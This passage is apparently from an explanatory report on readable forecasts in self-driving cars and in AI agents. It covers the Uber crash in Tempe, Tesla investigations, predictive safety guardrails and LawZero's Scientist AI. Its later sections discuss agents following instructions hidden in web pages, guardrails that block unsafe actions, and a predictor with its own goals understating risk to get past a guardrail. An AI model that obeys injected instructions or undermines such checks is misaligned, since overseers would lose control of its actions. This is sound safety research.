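The adjustment also ignores the drivable area that UniAD maps, because the formula above has no term for the edge of the road. When the adjustment moved a point by more than a meter, it took the plan off the drivable area 4.6% of the time and brought it back 0.6% of the time. An engineer could add a term for leaving the road, much as the bakery's manager could change her ordering rule without changing the forecast. But this fix would rely on an imperfect map. In the original tests, UniAD's drivable area had an overlap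 score of 69% with the true one, compared with 77.5% for a system that specialized in perception.

Other comparisons suggest that a network may not need so many readable outputs to plan well. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) introduced a network that does without most of the modules and hand-labelled 3D data. In open-loop tests, it ran faster than UniAD and had a lower collision rate three seconds ahead, 0.43% compared with 0.71%. The model in *UniUGP* (2025) uses only a front camera and had an average collision rate of 0.33%, close to the 0.31% of UniAD, which used a full set of cameras. However, its plans were further from the human driver's route, at 1.23 meters compared with 1.03 for UniAD.

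The choice of design within the middle group also matters. *WorkIng* (2026) compared small versions of UniAD and VAD on recordings of highway work zones. VAD is a similar system that represents the scene with lines and shapes. In daylight, VAD's plans collided 5.13% of the time at two seconds ahead, compared with 5.97% for UniAD's. At night, VAD's average distance from the human's route rose from 0.62 to 0.94 meters, slightly more than UniAD's 0.90.

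These tests compare complete systems that differ in their cameras, training data and planners. A better test of whether readable outputs worsen driving would train one network with them and one without, then let both drive in closed loop. UniAD's experiment came close, but it did not test its networks in closed loop.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents but does not assign legal blame. Its report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes an unusually detailed record of the driving system's forecasts.

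Uber's system was modular. It detected an object and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then forecast the object's path from its past positions and from a presumed goal, such as following the lane. If the path crossed the car's own, the system changed its plan or started an emergency procedure. At the investigators' request, Uber supplied a playback of the sensor data, as the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes, and the investigators used it to build this timeline:

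| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
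| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the forecasting software discarded her past positions. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane, while she walked steadily toward the car's path. The designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

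A second fault was in the decision rule. The system planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. The rule treated this as an emergency because avoiding a collision would have required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back the brakes for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. If braking within those limits still couldn't prevent the collision, the rule called for only a gradual slowdown and a warning sound. The car hit her at 39 mph.

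A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that better forecasting would have helped much more than removing the one-second pause alone. The car was about 48 meters from her 2.5 seconds before impact. If the system had forecast her path correctly then, the car could have stopped with braking of a little over 5 m/s², within both limits. If the forecast had still been wrong until 1.2 seconds before impact but the rule had skipped the pause, braking within the limits would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph.

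A different rule could still have made up for the late forecast. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's braking system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

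The third fault, which the NTSB named as the probable cause of the crash, was in human supervision. The operator had looked down toward her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction after she restarted the system 19 minutes before the crash. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

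Uber shared responsibility for this failure. The NTSB criticized its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation tends to cause. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). Its design relied on the operator in emergencies but did not alert her when the one-second pause began. The tablet showed her the route and the car's movement but not the changing forecasts, so the record of those forecasts helped only investigators after the crash.

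Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Each time a person or vehicle moved, engineers could have compared its forecast path with its real one. Checking the forecasts made just after the system reclassified an object might have exposed the fault without anyone getting hurt.

Uber later changed the forecasting part to keep an object's past positions when the system reclassified it. It also changed the decision rule so that the car would brake as hard as the system's limits allowed, even when braking couldn't prevent a collision, and let Volvo's emergency braking run alongside its own system. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the new software would have recognized the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Because the system had separate parts, each of these changes addressed a specific problem recorded in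 the log.

### Information lost between modules

The same log is evidence against modular design. The sensors had recorded the woman's successive positions, but the path forecast often received, in effect, only the current position of an unknown, stationary object. Hu and colleagues object more generally that engineers decide in advance what each module will pass on, and the next module can't recover anything they left out. Engineers also train each module for its own target, so a detector may use capacity on parked cars that don't affect the driving plan.

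Errors can also build up from one stage to the next. If detection, forecasting and planning are each right in 98% of situations, and a mistake in any of them makes the car act wrongly, the car acts correctly in only about 94%. In a network trained as a whole, the later parts can learn to rely less on earlier outputs that are often wrong. UniAD, for example, produced a reasonable plan despite missed objects, although one case doesn't show how often this happens.

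Engineers can reduce the loss without giving up separate modules. For example, a detector could pass on "60% bicycle, 30% vehicle, 10% other" and every past position, and the path forecast could use all of this. This is like giving the bakery a forecast of the whole distribution instead of just 100 loaves. People can still read such a message, but it becomes harder to follow as engineers add to it. UniAD's internal lists of numbers carry much more information than any of these messages, and nobody can check them directly.

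### What investigators had in recent Tesla cases

Tesla has described recent versions of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software as trained end to end. FSD still requires a driver to watch the road and take responsibility. In October 2024, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust. The summary of the investigation's first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, and about 2.4 million vehicles.

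NHTSA found that FSD often failed to recognize that its cameras could not see well, or warned the driver only just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Investigators therefore had some evidence of what the system had perceived, which a single policy with no readable outputs would not have given them. But the summary contains no sequence of classifications and forecast paths like the one from Tempe. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

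In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for much more, including crash-recorder data, messages between the car's components, and video with and without annotations for each crash. It also asked Tesla to recreate what the driver's screen would have shown, and to draw the system's planned path together with the relevant road users. These last two items are the closest to Uber's log. They would show what the system detected and the path it planned, but not where it predicted other road users would go, or whether it used the objects on the screen to plan that path.

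The comparison with the Tempe crash doesn't isolate the effect of the design. NHTSA's investigation includes older versions of FSD, and the agency does not report how Tesla trained the software in each crash. The NTSB also studied a single crash in depth, using comprehensive data from the company involved, while NHTSA is looking for a defect across millions of cars.

Some questions can be answered without a forecast. In June 2026, a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a person inside a house. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. In its preliminary findings, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the NTSB confirmed that he had engaged FSD, but vehicle data showed that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The pedal record was enough to establish the override,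 regardless of how the software was designed.

A readable forecast is useful only to overseers who can obtain it, and outsiders may see much less than investigators do. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that after a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man, the company's filing confirmed that driver assistance was engaged but redacted other details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem with other federal records. Reports can also arrive late. NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

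Public evidence about how commercial systems work internally is indirect. In 2023, Hu and colleagues listed Mobileye, Tesla and Nvidia as companies whose products share one network among several tasks, with a separate output for each. That list predates the versions of FSD that Tesla calls end-to-end. Regulators still ask about detection and response separately. In a 2025 inquiry into traffic violations, NHTSA asked whether FSD can accurately detect signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it can respond to them appropriately (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*). A developer can answer the two questions separately only if the system produces some readable output between camera and steering.

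### Approving a car by how it behaves

The European Union approves fully automated vehicles based largely on how the whole vehicle behaves. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), manufacturers must obtain type approval for automated driving systems. One annex lists the information manufacturers must supply, and another sets performance requirements for various scenarios and operating conditions, according to In Compliance Magazine's *EU Commission Issues Rules for Automated Driving Systems*. The European Commission amended the rules in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*.

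A scenario test can be used on any design. Suppose an examiner has a dummy push a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crosswalk. Whether a car is modular, runs a single policy or uses a network like UniAD, it passes only if it avoids the dummy. Uber's 2018 car might well have failed, and the examiner could then have kept it off the road without seeing its forecasts. For a basic decision about approval, good behavior tests can therefore replace some inspection of modules. They also avoid a weakness of inspection, since accurate intermediate outputs don't guarantee a safe plan.

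However, tests cover only a sample of the situations a car will meet. A car that passes 300 varied runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1% in such conditions, because a car with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of passing all 300. Ruling out much rarer failures takes far more runs, and even a large number of daylight runs provides little evidence of how the car will perform in fog.

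Readable forecasts can make each test run more informative. Uber's car could have passed the test with the dummy if it had happened to settle on one classification early enough. An examiner who saw only the car's behavior would have recorded a success. An examiner who also had the log could have noticed that the forecast restarted after the classification changed from "vehicle" to "other", and designed the next run to make the classification change at the worst moment.

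## Experiments with AI agents that forecast before they act

An AI agent working on a computer mainly needs to forecast the effects of its own actions, whereas much of a self-driving car's forecasting is about other road users. The agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, send messages or change settings. In the simplest design, the model reads the task and the results so far, then picks its next action. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. An agent setting up a project changes the computer's main copy of Python, a programming language, to a version that suits the project. The project runs, but other software that relied on the old version breaks, and fixing this may require reinstalling the whole system.

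An agent with a world model can get a prediction of what a change will do before making it, then choose something safer if needed, such as giving the project its own copy of Python. An overseer could read the same prediction before anything happens. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a language model choose actions while a separate world model estimates both current and future states. Estimating the current state matters because a simulation can hide what the agent doesn't know. Before a lane change, for example, a simulator may produce a future with no car in the blind spot, even though the driver doesn't know whether one is there.

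### World models that people can and cannot read

A world model can work without describing the world in terms that a person could check. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being given the rules. It turned the current position into a list of numbers and predicted how each possible move would change the list. Training rewarded only the predictions needed for planning: the immediate reward, the eventual result and the move that a longer search would choose. The numbers therefore didn't have to show where the pieces were.

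MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that was given the rules, at all three board games. An overseer could compare MuZero's predicted result with the final score, but might be unable to tell which pieces it expected on the board three moves later. MuZero's world model therefore closely resembles the decision-trained forecasts in the route experiments.

Language models usually forecast in words, which makes their forecasts easier to check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained an agent to predict what its tools would return. Among turns in which the agent's reasoning contained an explicit prediction, the share with a correct prediction rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, the agent correctly predicted that changing one setting on an email server would not be enough, because the server would reject unknown recipients before using that setting. Anyone could compare that prediction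 with the server's response.

### DeLLMa's four steps

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, built an early system that writes out each part of a decision. One of its tasks is to choose which fruit a farmer should plant. A language model first lists the unknown factors that matter, such as the weather, and a few possible values for each. It then labels each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and ordinary code converts the labels into probabilities. Next, the model ranks combinations of a fruit and an outcome by how well they meet the farmer's goal, and the code turns the rankings into scores. Finally, the code picks the fruit with the highest expected score:

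$$\text{Expected score}(a) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

Here a is the fruit, θ is one possible set of outcomes, P is its probability, and U is the score. There are too many possible sets to add up, so the code averages over a random sample.

The best version chose the most profitable fruit in 73.3% of problems when it used GPT-4. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model of the time, did so in 33.3% when asked directly. These results are weaker evidence than 120 independent problems would provide, because the 120 problems were all the possible choices among the same seven fruits in a single year. A system that ranked the seven correctly would solve every problem.

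Liu and colleagues present the separate steps as a way for people to audit a decision. But when they replaced the forecasts with equal probabilities for every value, in a version of the system that used less compute, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%, a loss of two problems. Gemini 1.5 also solved two fewer problems, and Claude 3 solved ten fewer. GPT-4's forecasts may have mattered so little because the model also had the market report when it ranked the outcomes, so its rankings could already favor the fruit with the best prospects in the report. This explanation is likelier than poor forecasting, since GPT-4's forecasts were fairly well calibrated. As with leakage in concept bottleneck models, information could reach the decision without passing through the forecast. A farmer might then correct the chance of a drought and still get the same recommendation.

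### Agents that can choose whether to look ahead

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models optional access to a world model. The tasks included pushing boxes around a puzzle and moving objects with a robot arm. The world model was a copy of the task, so its forecasts were accurate.

Average success rose slightly for two of the models, stayed level for one and fell for six. GPT-5 consulted the world model in 21% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick consulted it in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When the researchers required agents to simulate actions before taking them, average success fell on all four kinds of task. Agents often repeatedly simulated and replanned without making progress.

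Part of the harm may come from the rules of the test. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each simulation uses one of the agent's turns, so an agent that has 20 turns and must simulate every action first can take only 10 real actions. Even with perfect forecasts, it could then do worse than if it had not simulated at all.

### Forecasts that can block an action

SafePred, a predictive guardrail built by Chen and colleagues, forecasts the result of each action an agent proposes, rather than letting the agent decide when to look ahead. A language model predicts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, then lists any safety policies the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

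Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on agents that used GPT-4o. In WASP, a set of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in web pages, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety policies from 54.8% to 97.6%, and task success from 63.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, which checks actions without forecasting, reached 92.9% compliance and 76.2% success. On 100 tasks from two categories of OS-Harm, which tests agents in desktop programs, SafePred raised compliance from 87% to 99% and success from 22% to 35%.

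The evidence is weaker for delayed harm, which is the main reason to forecast. Chen and colleagues report 35% success on the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, but this conflicts with their other figures. The percentages fit a split of 44 tasks with long-term risks and 56 with short-term risks. With SafePred, the agent completed 35 of all 100 tasks and 24 of the 56 short-term ones, which leaves 11 of the 44 long-term ones, or 25%. Without a guardrail, it completed 10 of those 44. Compliance on these tasks rose from 41 to 44.

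SafePred also needs a capable predictor. With the two best predictors, success on OS-Harm was 35% and 38%. With four others, it was between 19% and 24%, about the same as with no guardrail, although compliance still rose to at least 92%.

### Three settings compared

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of offering a forecast from the effect of enforcing it. With no forecast, the agent just acted. With optional forecasts, it could request a world model's forecast for an action and ignore it. With blocking, the world model checked proposed actions, and a gate sent back any whose predicted risk was too high.

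Each of four models served as both the agent and its own world model. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which restricts the tools, files and information an agent may use. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, which simulates jobs such as cleaning a fan. For these, the table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

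| Agent | Digital safety, no forecast | Digital safety, optional | Digital safety, blocking | Household safe success, no forecast | Household safe success, optional | Household safe success, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
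| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

Optional forecasts changed digital safety scores by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. Some of this may be chance, since Zhao and colleagues' three baseline scores for Qwen, all without forecasts, range from 76.8 to 78.8. On the household tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra's safe success fell by 5.5 points when it had the option to consult the world model. It never did so, so forecasts cannot have caused the drop.

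On the digital tasks, agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of cases. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of unsafe actions becoming safe was at most 20%.

Blocking raised digital safety for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Task completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT-5.6 Terra but barely changed for the other two. Blocking used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as running without a forecast. On household tasks, it used about three times as many. There, it helped Gemini considerably, made GLM less safe and slightly lowered safe success for the others.

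Poor forecasts may explain some of these results. Zhao and colleagues used recorded tasks to test how well seven models forecast up to six actions ahead. Overall accuracy was often high even when a model missed many risky actions. If 10 actions in 100 are risky, a model that calls all 100 safe is 90% accurate and misses every risk. Several models also detected far fewer risks beyond the first action, which is where a predictive guardrail is supposed to be most useful.

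Choosing the action with the highest forecast creates another problem, because that forecast is often too high. Suppose every plan is really worth 10 points, and each forecast is equally likely to be 8 or 12. An agent that picks the higher of two forecasts will expect 11 points on average, and one that picks the highest of four will expect 11.75, but both will get 10. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports this pattern in Diplomacy, a board game in which players move simultaneously. When the agent did not know the other players' moves, considering more options raised its predicted gain but not its real one. An overseer who scores only the forecasts for chosen actions may therefore find them too optimistic, even if the forecasts for all the options are right on average.

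### Changing the forecast to see whether it matters

Even an accurate forecast helps only if it affects what the agent does. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the digital tasks by tampering with the forecasts in the blocking setting. They also replaced the forecast with the observed result of running the proposed action in a separate copy of the task. The table shows the results for two of the agents.

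| What the guardrail used | Qwen safety | Qwen completion | Gemini safety | Gemini completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 | 69.5 | 88.1 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 | Below 72.2 | Below 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Result of a test run | 84.7 | 78.3 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

In the irrelevant condition, the researchers replaced the forecast's explanation, policy details and suggested actions with irrelevant text and removed its numerical score, but kept its yes-or-no verdict on whether the action was risky. Instead of a warning about private data, for example, the agent might read that the workspace contained several folders and documents. Qwen's safety score did not fall, and GLM's rose. Qwen's safety gain therefore did not depend on the explanation, though it may have depended on the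 verdict. Qwen completed fewer tasks, perhaps because an agent that learns only that its action was unacceptable has to guess what to change. Gemini did worse on both safety and task completion, so it may have made more use of the explanation.

Reversing the forecast made the gate block actions that the world model had predicted to be safe and allow those it had predicted to be risky. Safety scores rose because the agents got almost nothing done, which left them few chances to break a rule. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety while receiving under 5% of the credit for task completion. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence of good forecasts unless the agent also completes its tasks.

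When test runs gave the agents real outcomes instead of forecasts, Gemini's safety score rose by 10 points and its completion rose slightly, so forecast errors had probably lowered both. Qwen and GLM became no safer. A test run shows only what one action does, and an agent can still break a rule in a later step.

### Reading a forecast to understand an action

These results suggest that an overseer should treat the verdict and the explanation differently. The gate follows a fixed rule, so if the record shows that it stopped an action because the risk score was too high, that is why the action didn't happen. The explanation, however, may have little to do with what the agent did next.

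When forecasting is optional, even the forecast's verdict may only confirm a choice the agent has already made. In one of Zhao and colleagues' digital tasks, an agent prepared a compliance report and then consulted the world model, which predicted no violation. The agent filed the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. An overseer who read only the forecast would have seen a reassuring reason for filing a report that the agent had prepared before consulting the model.

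A forecast can still help an overseer find a fault. In one household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still on. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check. Because the risk score fell while the danger stayed the same, an engineer reading the record would know to check the world model first.

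For simpler decisions, a model's stated probability can be a good guide to its actions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of disease but diagnoses it in 20 of them. If 15 of those 20 are ill, compared with 15 of the other 80, the model used information that its stated probability left out.

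In all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks, the model's stated probability lacked some information that its diagnosis contained. The amount was fairly small for the stronger models. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting disease by an average of 5% to 6% for two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a closer match between newer models' stated probabilities and their other answers. They asked each model 16 questions about each case, and the cases covered kidney disease, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful for predicting a model's other answers as all the remaining answers together. The probability should come from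 the same run as the decision, because when two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning.

Neither study changed a model's probability to see whether its decision would change too. An overseer who wants to control an agent by correcting its forecasts should test this, for example by editing forecasts in a copy of the task and checking that the agent changes its actions when it should and not when the edit is irrelevant.

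### Training a forecast to improve the safety check

Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a guard model to make forecasts that its own safety check could use. The guard reads what an agent has done so far and writes a summary of what is likely to follow. It then uses the summary to label the situation safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. The reward for a summary combines its match with the real continuation, S, and the quality of the safety labels that follow from it, U:

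$$\text{Reward} = (1 - \lambda)\,S + \lambda\,U$$

Xiong and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives accuracy and usefulness equal weight. A summary that scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.6 for usefulness then has a combined score of 0.7, while one that scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1.0 for usefulness has 0.75. Training can therefore favor a less accurate summary, such as one that exaggerates a real danger and so leads to the right label.

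Across four sets of safety tests, the average rate of successful attacks and other unsafe outcomes was 39.7% without a guard and 7.1% with this one. Six other defenses averaged 23.0%. The researchers then changed parts of the design and repeated three of the tests:

| Version of the guard | Harmless tasks completed | Average rate of unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 68.0% | 7.2% |
| Summary rewarded only for accuracy | 35.1% | 14.5% |
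| Summary rewarded only for usefulness | 39.2% | 12.9% |
| Forecasting and judging trained separately | 63.9% | 25.4% |
| No summary when in use | 55.7% | 12.3% |
| True summary of what followed | 68.0% | 5.2% |

Separate training had by far the worst safety result, possibly because a safety check trained separately has not learned to handle the forecaster's typical mistakes. In the last two rows, results got worse without the guard's summaries and better with true ones, which suggests that the guard does use them. But the true summaries describe how the risk unfolded, which partly reveals the answer. Irrelevant and reversed summaries, like those that Zhao and colleagues used, would be a stronger test.

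The table also doesn't show how accurate the summaries were, which an overseer would need to know before relying on them for anything else. And half the forecaster's reward depends on the safety label, a dependence that the safety case for a predictor without goals is meant to avoid. *WMLLM* (2026) rewards accuracy more directly. Its agent must predict the result of a proposed solution before trying it, and the prediction error becomes part of the training signal. The same model still chooses the solution, though, so it could in principle reduce its error by choosing solutions with predictable results.

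### Why the results differ

The studies disagree much less when they are grouped by whether a forecast could stop an action. Agents could ignore the forecasts in Qian and colleagues' main test and in Zhao and colleagues' optional setting, and performance changed little or got worse. SafePred, JANUS and the blocking setting could all stop an action, and they made agents safer on digital tasks.

The gain also depends on how much help an agent needs. GPT-4o violated safety policies in almost half of the WASP tasks, so SafePred had many mistakes to prevent. SafePred's main test also used a different model, Qwen3-Max, as the predictor, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison each model checked its own actions and could have missed the same danger twice. Self-checking can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen did no better when Gemini or DeepSeek made the forecasts.

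Some dangers are easier to forecast than others. When an agent proposes to obey an instruction hidden in a web page, the evidence is already on the screen. A household hazard can depend on physical details, and the safer action may be impossible, as with the power strip. JANUS was also trained on 75,180 examples from simulated tasks that included many of the kinds of attack in its tests, which gave it an advantage.

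SafePred combines forecasts with explanations and revised plans, so its total gain doesn't measure the value of forecasting alone. On the 44 tasks with long-term risks, removing the long-term forecast reduced the number completed from 11 to 10 and compliance from 100% to 93%. Removing the explanation of the risk left compliance at 100% but cut the number completed to 7. When Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's explanations with irrelevant text, it also stayed safe but finished less of its work. In both cases, blocking seems to have provided most of the safety, while the explanation helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task.

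## The argument for a predictor with no stake in outcomes

The guardrails in those experiments used ordinary language models to forecast harm. If a forecasting model had goals of its own, it could understate the risk of actions that served those goals, and the guardrail would allow those actions. LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, wants to build a predictor without such goals and use it to check other AI systems.

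An older form of this idea comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who argued in 2012 that developers could build advanced AI as a tool instead of an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driver free to go another way, whereas an agent would work out the route and then drive the car itself.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outperform tools and so displace them. An agent doesn't wait for a person to approve each step, which is a large advantage in areas such as financial trading. It can also learn faster because it chooses what to look at and what to try. In the bakery, an agent could order 200 loaves on a few Saturdays to find out how much demand the shop misses when it sells out. A tool would have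 to estimate this from sales records that earlier orders had distorted.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a system that can act but whose predictor has no goals.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

A language model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Later training rewards answers that people approve of, which may teach the model to influence people. Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to these two sources and propose a design meant to remove both.

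The proposal starts with software that would sort every record in the data into one of two types. Measurements, program outputs and proofs would count as facts. Almost everything else would be recorded as a statement somebody made, with its source and date. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record only that the company said so, and the predictor would treat the product's safety as an unknown to estimate.

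Suppose the product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone comments. The company would call a safe product safe 95% of the time and an unsafe one safe 80% of the time, so its claim that the product is safe raises the probability of safety only to 54%. An independent laboratory would pass 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones. If the laboratory also passes this product, the probability rises to 91%. A model that imitated the company would just repeat that the product is safe.

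This calculation is a Bayesian update. It starts with a prior, the probabilities before seeing the evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probabilities afterwards. Scientist AI's training target is the posterior for a vast collection of statements, given the whole data set:

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is the data set of n records, and Pₙ is the posterior. Nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly at this scale, so the trained predictor, Q, approximates it. A second model, the Explainer, can generate statements that bear on a question, such as whether the product failed an earlier inspection. Q estimates their probabilities and uses them in its answer. An overseer could read these statements, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might encode beliefs that the statements never express. Steerling-8B's unnamed channel creates a similar problem.

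The data set stays fixed throughout training, and no part of training may depend on what the predictor's answers cause. Engineers may not choose between two saved versions by comparing the errors they make after release. They may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Training on a fixed record of past matches does not reward a predictor for making its predictions come true.

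Any goals belong in the outer code, which people can read and audit. Before releasing an answer, this code uses Q to estimate the probability of a harm H that the designers have specified, both with the answer released and with it withheld. It then compares the two on a log-odds scale:

$$\text{Added risk} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}}$$

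The code withholds the answer if the added risk reaches a threshold. In LawZero's example, a user wants to know whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% estimate would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the added risk would be about 3.7, meaning the odds of harm would be about 42 times as high with the answer as without it.

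The same check can serve as a predictive guardrail on an agent's actions, such as installing a software patch. The complete system may therefore be an agent even though its predictor is not.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit. They group predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior, and prove that at every step of training

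$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Among randomly initialized networks with the same loss, some fraction are dangerous predictors. R is the largest value of that fraction at any level of loss, and C is an upper limit on how much training can multiply the fraction at a given loss. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, training would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor.

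The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

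The paper gives this figure only as an illustration. The figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent, which the theorem does not assume. One mistaken belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 1,000 held that belief, R would be at least about one in 1,000 at that level of loss. A neural network uses the same parameters to answer many questions, so errors with a shared cause seem much more likely than independent ones.

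The argument about C is that training contains no signal that favors harmful consequences, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only through an accidental correlation. This is plausible, but it doesn't give a value for C. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Sampling randomly initialized networks doesn't solve this, because they almost never predict well, and the fraction that matters is how many of the networks that do predict well are dangerous. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but they couldn't prove it by failing to find any.

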